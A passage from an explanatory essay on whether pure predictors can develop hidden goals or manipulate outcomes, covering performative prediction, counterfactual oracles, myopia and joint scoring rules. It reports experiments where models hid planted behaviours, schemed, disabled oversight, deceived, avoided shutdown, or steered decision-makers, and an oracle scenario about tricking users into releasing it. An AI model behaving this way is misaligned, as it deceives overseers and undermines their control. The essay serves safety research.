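Cohen had earlier raised a different difficulty in a 2021 post, *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*. The agents can't see which part of their universe the program reads out. In a small program with 80 entries in its output table, and three possible instructions for each, they would face 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 10³⁸, and have no way to tell which is real. Christiano answered that they could write their message in many places at once, and that an ordinary sensor on Earth is also a very obscure thing for a program to read. They could use fewer resources by making the attempt with a probability of only 1%, which would reduce the weight of their hypothesis by about 7 bits. Cohen objected that sensible agents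 don't choose their projects at random, and the exchange ended without agreement. Cole Wyeth had also been sceptical, because he thought that if an ideal reasoner suspects it is in a simulation, then so should we. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he says he now partly accepts the argument.

### How much of this applies to a neural network?

The universal prior allows a program to run for billions of years before it produces anything, but an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each answer, too little to simulate a universe with evolving inhabitants. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist raises a related doubt about versions of the prior that limit computing time. The agents would have to understand the predictor well enough to control it while using less computing power than it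 does. Someone replied in the same discussion that this is quite possible, because some ways to solve a problem are far more efficient than others.

Networks also don't weigh hypotheses exactly by program length. Christiano says in *Better priors as a safety problem* that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes networks need more data and generalise in ways we wouldn't endorse. Researchers don't understand well which of several equally accurate networks training tends to find. This makes it hard to apply the argument to real networks, or to rule out hidden goals on the grounds that training prefers simple solutions.

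David Matolcsi offers a version of the argument that doesn't depend on the universal prior, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). A very capable predictor might consider whether it is in a simulation whose makers want to influence its answers. If it thinks this likely, it may give the answers those makers would reward, and people in the real world would receive the same answers. The predictor only has to reason about a universe containing such makers, not run one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats this as a real risk for a predictor that considers many possible sources for its data, and favours one that assumes a fixed physical source, such as a gauge at a particular airport. None of this is a practical concern for a rain network, but it is a reason not to assume that an ideal predictor must be safe.

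### What experiments have found

Several recent experiments bear on hidden goals, but they involve very different kinds of training. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in models to test whether an investigator could detect them. They started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model already trained beyond plain text prediction, and made 56 models from it, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. To plant a behaviour, they trained the model to predict either 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour.

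Another AI system investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, with ten guesses allowed per investigation. Using ordinary conversation alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for looking inside the network helped with some of the models trained on documents but made little difference with those trained on conversations. So fitting a model to text can give it a tendency that it doesn't disclose when asked, and even an investigator who knows that something is there will often miss it. The experiment doesn't measure how often such tendencies arise when nobody plants them.

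Checking the training text isn't a complete safeguard either. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by other researchers, who told one language model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. When they trained a second model to predict those lists, it sometimes developed a preference for cats, though the lists never mentioned them. The effect appeared in models from OpenAI and two smaller open models. The paper attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole network, so it may not occur when developers train a predictor from scratch.

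The most striking cases of deception come from models trained for more than prediction. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) summarises tests in which five leading models schemed to achieve goals given in their instructions. Some introduced subtle errors into their work or tried to disable oversight, and OpenAI's o1 kept up its deception in over 85% of follow-up questions. In later tests on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, training against scheming greatly reduced covert actions but didn't eliminate them. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that their developers keep close to a purely predictive base model. The tests therefore provide little evidence about what prediction alone would produce. In the first group of tests, the goals also came from the instructions, so they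 weren't hidden goals produced by training.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) examined models with only predictive training. The researchers trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable settings, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models differed only in what their training text said about AI. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two options, one of them a misaligned action such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. One set of questions matched scenarios in the documents added to the training text, and the other did not.

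| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The differences partly remained after further training on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training data included text about well-behaved AI.

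These models could choose to avoid shutdown without wanting to stay on. A good predictor of web text will predict what an AI assistant in such a text would probably do, and the results changed with the texts roughly as this would suggest. A test for a hidden goal would instead need questions on which a purely predictive model gives a worse forecast than it is capable of, with errors that consistently favour some outcome, as the umbrella network's do once commuters start reading the bulletin.

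## What goes wrong when a prediction changes the event it predicts?

The umbrella network exaggerates the chance of rain because it has a goal concerning commuters. A forecaster whose only goal is a good score can also gain by misreporting, if its forecasts affect what happens. Unlike rain, many of the events people most want forecast respond to the forecast.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank judges that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The word comes from the philosophy of language, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). A performative utterance is a sentence whose main purpose is to do something, such as make a promise, rather than to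 describe something.

Economists noticed the problem long before computer scientists did. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces it to a 1928 thesis by Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and also Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used theorems from topology to show that some forecasts, called fixed points, remain correct even after their publication has influenced the outcome.

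For a yes-or-no event, there is usually a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still correct after its release has affected the event. If the resulting probability is plotted against the released forecast and the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal, somewhere between 0 and 1. But if people respond at a sharp threshold, the curve can jump over the diagonal. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid-19 example in which policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half then guarantees few cases, and any other forecast guarantees many, so no forecast is correct.

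### Two rules for choosing an answer

Suppose a town asks a trusted system whether its petrol stations will run dry this weekend. If the system says nothing, the chance is 30%. If it announces a shortage, drivers rush to fill their tanks and the chance rises to 90%. If it announces that there will be no shortage, some drivers relax and the chance falls to 20%.

One rule is to output the answer that is most likely to be true. The chance of a shortage is 30%, so the system answers "no shortage". Another rule is to output the answer that is most likely to be true given that the system outputs it. "No shortage" would be right 80% of the time if the system said it, and "shortage" would be right 90% of the time, so the system answers "shortage" and empties the pumps.

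Only the second rule compares the worlds that different answers would produce, although both sound like requests for accuracy and neither mentions a preference about petrol. A system that follows the second rule selects its outputs because of their consequences, so it is an agent in the sense used here, even if the only consequence it values is being right. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, call predictors of the first kind "consequence-blind" and those of the second kind "consequence-aware". A consequence-blind predictor may be less accurate as a result. If the town's system published its figure of 30%, and drivers reacted to it, the true chance would no longer be exactly 30%.

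### A forecast that scores best by being false

Publishing a probability can also change the event it predicts. Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability p that a concert will sell out. People hurry to buy tickets if they expect a sell-out, so the actual probability rises with p, say as 0.2 + 0.6p. A forecast of 0 then leads to a 20% chance of a sell-out, and a forecast of 1 leads to an 80% chance.

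A correct forecast has to satisfy p = 0.2 + 0.6p, and the only solution is 0.5. If the forecaster is scored by the squared gap between forecast and outcome, a proper scoring rule, the expected penalty again divides into divergence and entropy, listed in the table as the penalties for misreporting and for uncertainty. Boeken and colleagues note that if q is the actual probability, the divergence is (p − q)² and the entropy is q(1 − q).

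| Forecast | Actual chance of a sell-out | Cost of misreporting | Cost of uncertainty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The total simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.5, so the only correct forecast gets the worst score. The best scores go to forecasts of 0 and 1, which are the furthest from the truth. A forecaster who announces that a sell-out is certain is wrong by 20 percentage points, but the announcement also makes the concert much easier to predict, which lowers the total by more than the error raises it.

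Log loss discourages forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 because its penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite, but it still rewards exaggeration. For this concert, the forecasts with the lowest expected loss are about 0.83 and 0.17. Forecasting 0.83 makes the actual chance about 0.70 and gives an expected loss of 0.665, compared with 0.693 for the correct forecast.

The result depends on how strongly the forecast affects the event. In this example, each percentage point added to the forecast adds 0.6 points to the actual chance. If it added less than half a point, and the correct forecast were still 0.5, that forecast would have the best squared-error score instead of the worst. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) finds a similar threshold in a more general setting. Above that threshold, the usual methods for finding a self-consistent model lead to the one that performs worst. Perdomo also proves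 that forecasts can match outcomes by every statistical test of a certain broad kind, yet explain none of the variation in those outcomes. For example, when the concert forecaster always says 0.5, half the concerts sell out, as predicted, but the forecast doesn't indicate which ones.

### How far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth

A forecaster with weaker influence still gains by misreporting, unless the correct forecast is exactly 0.5. For example, a more popular band might have a 0.49 + 0.3p chance of selling out, where p is the forecast. The correct forecast is then 0.70. Raising it to 0.71 creates an error of 0.007, which adds its square, about 0.00005, to the expected penalty. But it also raises the actual chance to 0.703, which reduces uncertainty and lowers the expected penalty by about 0.0012, roughly 25 times what the error adds. The forecaster keeps gaining by exaggerating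 up to a forecast of 0.85, where the actual chance is 0.745.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one fixed point (a forecast that matches the probabilities it brings about) in which some other forecast scores better. They also prove that if the influence of forecasts varies smoothly and somewhat randomly from one situation to another, the best-scoring forecast will almost never be a fixed point, except perhaps when it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found that strictly proper rules fail to deter forecasters from manipulating yes-or-no events.

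Oesterheld and colleagues also limit how large the distortion can be. Let L be the greatest influence a forecast can have, so that moving it by one percentage point moves the actual probability by at most L points. For a yes-or-no event scored by squared error, the best-scoring forecast p satisfies

|p − actual probability| ≤ L × |p − ½|

and, if L is less than 1,

|p − fixed point| ≤ L/(1 − L) × |p − ½|

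For the popular band, L is 0.3 and p is 0.85, so the first limit is 0.105 and the second is 0.15. The forecast reaches both limits exactly. The first limit approaches 0 as L does, which is reassuring when few people act on the forecast. But the second grows rapidly as L approaches 1, and above 1 the proof gives no useful limit on the distance from a fixed point.

The researchers generated 1,000 random situations with five possible outcomes and found the best-scoring forecast in 948 of them. They treated each forecast as a point with five coordinates and measured straight-line distances. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the probabilities it produced and 0.15 away from the fixed point. In a quarter of the cases, it was more than 0.138 away from the probabilities it produced. These results show that large errors can occur without a carefully chosen example. However, the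 situations were invented and had simple linear effects, so the results don't indicate how large the errors would be in finance or politics.

If there are only two outcomes, a designer can choose a scoring rule that brings the best forecast as close to a fixed point as desired. With three or more outcomes, this is impossible if the designer knows only the value of L. Even an exact fixed point may not be good enough, because there can be several.

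### When more than one forecast would come true

Suppose savers watch a newspaper's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, and the forecast has three fixed points, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, each of which would be the true probability of a run if published. The expected squared error of a correct forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at either extreme and 0.25 in the middle. The two extremes therefore score equally well, and better than the middle, though the bank will probably survive if the newspaper publishes 0.05 and collapse if it publishes 0.95. Some accidental feature of the forecaster may then determine which one it publishes, and so what happens to the bank.

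Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", published on LessWrong in October 2019, is the best-known treatment of this problem. The makers of a forecasting machine want only accuracy, but the machine interferes with the world in ways they didn't intend. If it predicts that stocks will rise, people buy and stocks rise, but a prediction that stocks will fall also comes true. Either prediction would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the machine should make.

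*Predictors as Agents*, a post on the same forum, describes a smaller case. Alice and Bob work in an AI laboratory, and each suspects the other of plotting. Bob asks the laboratory's predictor what Alice will do. If it predicts that she will publicly denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him on an important issue, he tries to make peace, and she supports him. The post argues that the predictor would choose whichever future was simpler to predict, so a system trained only to predict could end up behaving like an agent. In an extreme version, the predictor finds a speech that makes everyone who hears it repeat it and then behave very predictably.

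The post's author later concluded that the argument was wrong and explained why at the top of the post. Suppose the predictor currently gives a 70% chance to a quarrel and a 30% chance to peace, and chooses which to announce at random with those probabilities. Each announcement comes true. The records will then show quarrels 70% of the time and peace 30%, just as the predictor already expects. Further training teaches it to describe both futures in more detail, but doesn't make it announce peace more often, even if peace is easier to predict. Its proportions may drift, probably towards whichever future is simpler for that kind of model to learn, but nothing pushes them towards a better score.

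Even after the correction, Alice and Bob will quarrel most of the time because of the predictor's output. But the correction shows that being able to raise a score by influencing events is different from being trained to do so.

### When the incentive has any effect

A high score can shape a forecaster only if something responds to it. This can happen if the results of released forecasts feed back into training, if they affect which forecasters people keep using, or if the forecaster itself has the goal of scoring well. A network that is trained on old weather records, never changes afterwards and has no goals of its own meets none of these conditions. Its forecasts may still influence events, but the chance to improve its score that way doesn't affect what it reports.

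Feedback alone isn't enough either, because it matters how training uses the results. In the first concert example, if the forecaster starts by predicting 0, about 20% of such concerts sell out. Its designers fit it to those results, so it next predicts 0.2, and 32% sell out. The next forecasts are 0.32, 0.392 and 0.435, and they keep approaching 0.5. Each round of fitting finds the forecast that would have best matched the latest results, without accounting for how a different forecast would have changed them. Ordinary retraining therefore leads to the correct forecast, even though it has the worst score.

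Suppose the promoter instead hires many forecasters, each with a fixed habit, and keeps those with the lowest average error. Forecasters who always say 0 or always say 1 will average 0.20, and honest ones who say 0.5 will average 0.25, so the promoter will dismiss the honest ones. The survivors don't need to understand ticket sales or want a good score, because the promoter selects them only by their error. Hudson gives economic competition between AI systems as one way this selection could happen in practice.

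Retraining is safer in this respect, but it can still lead to a bad outcome by accident. Oesterheld and colleagues give a formula for a bank run with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Repeated retraining moves a forecaster that starts at 0.5 down to 0.1, and one that starts at 0.7 up to 0.9. The starting prediction therefore determines whether a bank run becomes likely, even though retraining isn't designed to cause one.

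People can add to the drift. In the comments on John_Maxwell (2019), *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, Demski imagines someone who often asks the machine what they will do, and usually does what it predicts if they can. This makes the person's behaviour slightly more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. Together, the machine and the person gradually find a self-fulfilling prophecy, even though the machine isn't searching for one.

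The remaining possibility is that the forecaster values its own score. It then needs no feedback after release, only an internal search that compares how accurate each possible forecast would turn out to be. Old records don't protect against this, or against the umbrella network, because, as Rubi and Johannes point out, they contain no cases in which the system's own prediction affected the outcome.

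Researchers disagree about whether training would tend to produce a predictor of this kind. John_Maxwell expected the Predict-O-Matic to be consequence-blind by default. Its picture of the world might include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic, but it would treat that machine like any other object, just as people don't understand their own brains simply by having them. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. He argued that a predictor that has to model itself would hold the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its description of the world. Using the same machinery for both would be simpler, and training favours simple models.

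Hubinger's argument gives a reason to expect a capable predictor to recognise itself, but not necessarily to try to raise its score. A system could predict that the town will hear its answer and still follow the rule of ignoring the answer's effects. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought the training data would be decisive. If a system's predictions affect the data it is scored on, training should eventually favour a model that finds fixed points. If the system learns only from data it can't affect, and its designers then freeze it, it probably won't behave this way.

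### Experiments on learners that change their own data

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested which training methods would exploit such an opportunity. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data that the learner itself causes. The main experiments compared ordinary training with population-based training, in which many learners train side by side. At regular intervals, the program replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate.

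In the first test, a learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The best prediction for the current round was zero for both. But if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would stop varying on the next round and become easy to predict. So the learner could accept a larger error now to get a smaller one later. Learners with ordinary training almost never did this. Large populations of learners often did, especially when the program replaced learners frequently.

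The second test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's score by one point. A learner that always defects averages −½ per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the learners to maximise only the current round's score, so they should have defected. Ordinary learners did, but large populations of learners often learned to cooperate.

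Cooperation sometimes appeared even when the program selected learners after every round, which seems too soon for it to reward an investment. The researchers think the program was responding to a correlation. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to be in a better position. They found the same effect without a population of learners in Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, although it was supposed to value only the present round.

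The last experiment simulated a news site. The learner predicted which type of article each visitor would click on and placed that type at the top of the page. Seeing an article increased a visitor's interest in similar ones, and visitors who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Over 20 trials, populations of 20 learners became accurate faster than ordinary learners, but they also changed visitors' interests more and the mix of visitors faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of visitor. The extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that a learner must be fairly good at the task before it can benefit from changing its audience. Rotating learners between copies of the environment, a remedy that worked well in the first two tests, did not work well here.

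These learners were tiny and the researchers built the opportunities for influence into their environments, so we can infer little about large models from the numbers. The comparison between training methods is more informative because the task and the measure of success stayed the same, yet adding a stage of selection was enough to make the learners exploit their influence.

Hudson later produced the effect more directly. In a simulated world with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes, a model predicted what would follow each action, and a decision-maker used the predictions to choose one. Hudson let the training adjust the model according to both the accuracy of its predictions and their effect on the choice. The model became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, because it steered the choice towards actions with predictable results. Its accuracy across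 all eight actions improved at first but then fell sharply, and the decision-maker stopped getting better results. Hudson built this incentive into the training deliberately, so the experiment shows the incentive's effects but not how often it would arise by accident.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of ordinary training. It studies "no-regret" methods, which include common forms of gradient descent. Over time, such a method does about as well on average as the best single model would have done on the same data. Farina and Perdomo prove that if the designers keep the models from successive rounds and choose among them at random, the mixture becomes self-consistent, meaning that no other model would do better on the data the mixture produces. This holds however people react to the predictions, even in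 cases like the Covid-19 example, where no single forecast is correct. The result explains why repeated retraining needn't lead to a runaway feedback loop, but a self-consistent mixture can still score as badly as the concert forecaster who always says 0.5.

Language models now also learn from text that earlier models wrote. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers repeatedly trained models on generated text. The quality and variety of the text could decline, and its political slant could grow, shrink or reverse, depending on the human writing the process started from. The models changed their own future data without being rewarded for it, so such a shift in a deployed system isn't by itself evidence that the system is pursuing a better score.

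## Can a predictor be made indifferent to its own influence?

A forecaster can gain from influencing events only if its score depends on those events. Stuart Armstrong proposed removing that dependence by scoring an oracle only on answers that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this design a counterfactual oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017).

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

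After the oracle computes an answer, a random device determines what happens to the answer. Usually the system shuts the oracle down with a score of zero and then shows the answer to the users. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, which is called an erasure. After an erasure, an automatic process waits for the outcome, compares it with the hidden answer using a proper scoring rule, and gives the oracle the resulting score.

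As a worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke model an oracle that has the goal of escaping from its computer, and they assume that at least one possible answer would trick the users into releasing it. Giving that answer wouldn't raise the oracle's score, which is fixed at zero before anyone can read the answer. During an erasure, the oracle is rewarded for accuracy, but nobody reads the answer and so nobody can be tricked. The best answer is therefore the expected outcome given that an erasure occurs. The argument requires a scoring process that the oracle can't tamper with.

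Suppose the erasure rate is 1% and users ask 10,000 questions. They read about 9,900 of the answers, and the oracle trains only on the other 100 or so, which users never see. The low rate doesn't change which answer is best, because it multiplies the expected score of every possible answer by 0.01. But it slows learning. At 50 questions a day, the oracle gets about one scored example every two days, so 1,000 examples take more than five years.

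Users also mustn't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. Otherwise, the first oracle could predict that they would read the second one's answer, and its own answer would no longer describe a world without a forecast. Rubi and Johannes expect people to break this rule, perhaps by rewording the question, because they will still want an answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If the forecast was public, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones. By the experiment's formula, a fully trained network's public forecasts are too low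 by 3.75 on average. For the company that would have earned 6, only a public forecast of 10.5 would come true, and nothing in the network's training favours that forecast.

More training can't close this gap, because the oracle is predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. Such predictions are often suitable as warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that turn out false because someone acted on them. But an investor who wants to know what a company will earn after the forecast comes out needs a prediction that accounts for the forecast's effects. The oracle's answers can also be unhelpful for making choices. For example, it can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone would test the treatment anyway after an erasure.

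*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* restates the idea in machine-learning terms and quotes Paul Christiano on its main advantage. The system decides whether to use an answer for training only after the oracle has given it, so the oracle can't behave well in training and differently afterwards. This would make it harder for the umbrella network, which forecasts honestly until its training records end, to exaggerate undetected. At a 1% erasure rate, there is a 63% chance that training will catch at least one of its first 100 exaggerated forecasts, and a 99% chance for the first 500. But any single answer has a 99% chance of reaching its readers unchecked, so the method gives little protection against an answer that does immediate damage.

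The same post lists dangers that erasure doesn't remove. If the oracle predicts that a hostile government or another AI system will seize control of its scoring process, it might give the answers that the new controller would reward. It might also perform very badly while adjusting to new conditions.

Influence can also return if several organisations run counterfactual oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which its own answer is hidden but the other's is public. Suppose two oracles forecast the profit of the company that would earn 6, and either forecast alone has the effect in the formula. If one forecasts 6, the other learns to forecast 7.8, which moves the first to 8.88, and so on until both are close to 10.5. The oracles converge on the self-fulfilling forecast even though neither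 has been rewarded for a forecast that people read. Their owners could prevent this by hiding all their answers on the same occasions, which would require them to cooperate.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the oracle's own calculations, so users always get an answer. But nobody can directly check the oracle's beliefs about a world where its answer goes unread, because that world never occurs. Rubi and Johannes warn that training may then lead the oracle to imagine a world that is easier to predict but less accurate.

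### Scoring each answer alone

A predictor might also give a poor answer now because it will lead to easier questions later. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%, and a forecast of 90% would prompt users to ask next about a desert where rain has a 1% chance. The expected log loss is 0.76 for the exaggerated forecast and 0.06 for an accurate desert forecast, a total of 0.82. If the predictor instead reported 70% and was then asked another question with the same odds, two accurate forecasts would have a total expected loss of 1.22. A predictor that minimises its total loss would therefore exaggerate. A myopic predictor minimises only the loss on its present answer, so it reports 70%, which has an expected loss of 0.61, compared with 0.76 for reporting 90%.

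Myopia removes some strange incentives to influence what users ask. Rubi and Johannes note that a predictor trying to maximise its total accuracy would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one trying to minimise its total error would benefit from getting no more questions. Both goals fit the same training records, but they would lead the predictor to steer its users in opposite directions.

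Armstrong and O'Rourke also need myopia for their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 possible answers, but the question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. But if they can score the first half only after seeing the second, the two oracles can each deliver a harmless half of a dangerous message. To prevent this, the designers have to settle each score before they ask for the next part.

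Even when answers are scored separately, an answer can still affect its own score. The system in the town with the petrol stations can empty the pumps with a single announcement, and this can improve its score on that announcement even if it doesn't care about later questions. In an example from Rubi and Johannes, forecasting an 80% chance of some event makes the chance 80%, and forecasting 30% makes it 30%. The expected log losses are about 0.50 and 0.61 respectively, so a myopic predictor that seeks the best score announces 80%. A predictor that only reports its beliefs has no preference between the two forecasts, so something else has to determine which it gives.

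Myopia also doesn't limit how long a question stays open. If the question is who will govern a country in ten years, everything that affects the answer during those years affects a single score. Rubi and Johannes distinguish a predictor that aims for the best expected score when it answers from one that aims for the best score in hindsight. Given the chance, the hindsight predictor would act to make its earlier forecast come true. Designers could limit the system to questions that resolve within minutes, but then it couldn't make most of the forecasts people want.

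A predictor may also distort today's answer if it treats its choice as evidence about what other runs of the same program will choose. Distorting the answer would then imply that earlier and later runs will distort theirs in ways that help today's score. Rubi and Johannes call this acausal reasoning, since today's answer doesn't cause the others, and conclude that it can cancel the benefits of myopia.

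Whether ordinary training produces myopia depends on the method. In the discussion of *Counterfactual Oracles*, one participant described a learner whose settings the training program completely randomises after every failure and leaves alone after every success. The networks that last are those that keep succeeding, including by making later questions easy, even though each round seems to depend only on the present answer. Gradient descent, the usual method, instead makes small adjustments that push a network away from any setting that worsens the present answer. This gives some reason to expect myopia, but gradient descent pushes against planning ahead only if planning reduces accuracy during training. When a network trains on old records, its answers can't affect later questions, so a far-sighted network may never have to give up accuracy.

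### Scoring predictors against each other

People usually respond to a forecast by making a decision, so a predictor could instead forecast what would follow each possible decision. Boeken and colleagues call these conditional forecasts. Such forecasts let people choose an action openly, but they also give the predictor a way to influence the choice.

Hudson illustrates this with an intensive care unit. A certain kind of patient has a 90% chance of dying with ordinary care and a 20% chance with extra care. An honest predictor reports both figures, the hospital provides extra care, and the expected log loss is 0.50. Suppose the predictor instead claims that 95% would die with extra care. The hospital then withholds it, and the predictor's honest forecast of 90% for ordinary care has an expected loss of only 0.33. No outcome exposes the lie, because nobody receives the extra care. Othman and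 Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule for a single predictor can solve this problem if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

Hudson's remedy is to use at least two predictors and give each its own score minus the average score of the others. If there are n predictors, a is the action taken and s is a strictly proper score on which higher is better, predictor i receives

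s(i's forecast for a) − [sum of s(j's forecast for a) over all other predictors j] / (n − 1)

These joint scores always add up to zero. If the hospital's choice makes deaths easier to predict, everyone's ordinary score rises by the same amount and the gain cancels out. The table shows the expected results for two predictors, A and B, who know the true chances and both report 90% for ordinary care. The hospital averages their forecasts and chooses the care with the lower predicted chance of death.

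| A's forecast with extra care | B's forecast with extra care | Hospital's choice | A's joint score | B's joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Extra care | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 20% | Extra care | −1.91 | +1.91 |
| 95% | 95% | Ordinary care | 0 | 0 |

If A lies alone, the hospital still provides extra care and A scores worse for its false forecast. If both lie, neither gains anything, and either could earn 1.91 by switching to the truth. An equilibrium is a situation in which no predictor can do better by changing only its own forecasts, so joint lying is not an equilibrium.

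The main theorem applies when there are at least two predictors, all of them know the true probabilities, and the client judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gives for it. It is then an equilibrium for every predictor to be honest, and in every equilibrium the client takes the action it would choose if it knew the truth. The proof relies on every predictor expecting a score of zero in equilibrium. If one predictor makes a bad action look better than the best one, another can forecast the bad action truthfully without changing the client's choice, and earn a positive score. If one makes the best action look worse than it is, another can forecast that action truthfully, get the client to choose it, and also earn a positive score. With exactly two predictors, averaging their forecasts also works for clients with ordinary consistent preferences.

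Under the theorem, predictors have no reason to lie about rejected actions, but they don't always have a reason to be accurate about them. Hudson shows that the client can get strict honesty about every action by choosing an action on which the predictors disagree whenever one exists. But this works only if the predictors make no errors, since even slight noise would make the choice effectively random. Another result shows that any scoring rule that treats outcomes alike and achieves the honesty in the main theorem must have this zero-sum form, so such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

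The client's list of actions also has to be detailed enough. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecasts can still influence what the diner orders. A long list can still be practical, because the client can split the actions into two groups, ask which group to choose from, and repeat the process within that group. About 20 comparisons are enough for a million actions.

Hudson tested the rule in the simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where ordinary training had taught a model to steer decisions. One version scored the model against a frozen copy of itself. The other used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model. Both versions improved accuracy for the chosen action and across all eight, and the decision-maker's results kept improving past the point where they levelled off under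 ordinary training.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between the two dropout forecasts reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the incentive to manipulate, which stood in for training on historical data. Competition with an identical copy had about the same effect as removing the incentive, because it changed the model's settings in nearly the same way. The results held with the squared-error score, with more than two predictors, and after earlier training on historical data. But the experiments used a small, artificial world, and Hudson lists tests on real data as a next step.

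The assumption of shared knowledge is the weakest part. Suppose predictor B knows nothing about medicine and always says 50%. B's expected log loss is 0.69 whatever the hospital does, so it no longer cancels A's gain. If A is honest, the hospital provides extra care and A's joint score is 0.19. If A claims that 95% would die with extra care, the average predicted death rate is 72.5% with extra care and 70% with ordinary care, so the hospital chooses ordinary care and A's score rises to 0.37. *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a less formal account of the work, expresses doubt that any rule can guarantee honesty when predictors have private information.

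Using copies of one model would give the predictors the same knowledge, but each copy must treat the other's answer as fixed. If a copy reasons that the other will always give the same answer it does, both will score zero whatever they say, and honesty has no advantage. Competition also creates a problem if the predictors can do more than predict. In one example from the discussion of the work, everyone expects Bob to win an election, and a predictor bribes him to withdraw and then bets on Alice. The bribe improves only that predictor's score, so competition doesn't cancel the incentive to influence the outcome.

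*Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* describes a system with beliefs and no goals as a fine idea in principle, but says nobody knows whether one is possible. It therefore assumes that the predictors seek good scores, and uses joint scoring to try to make this harmless.

### Training on a fixed record

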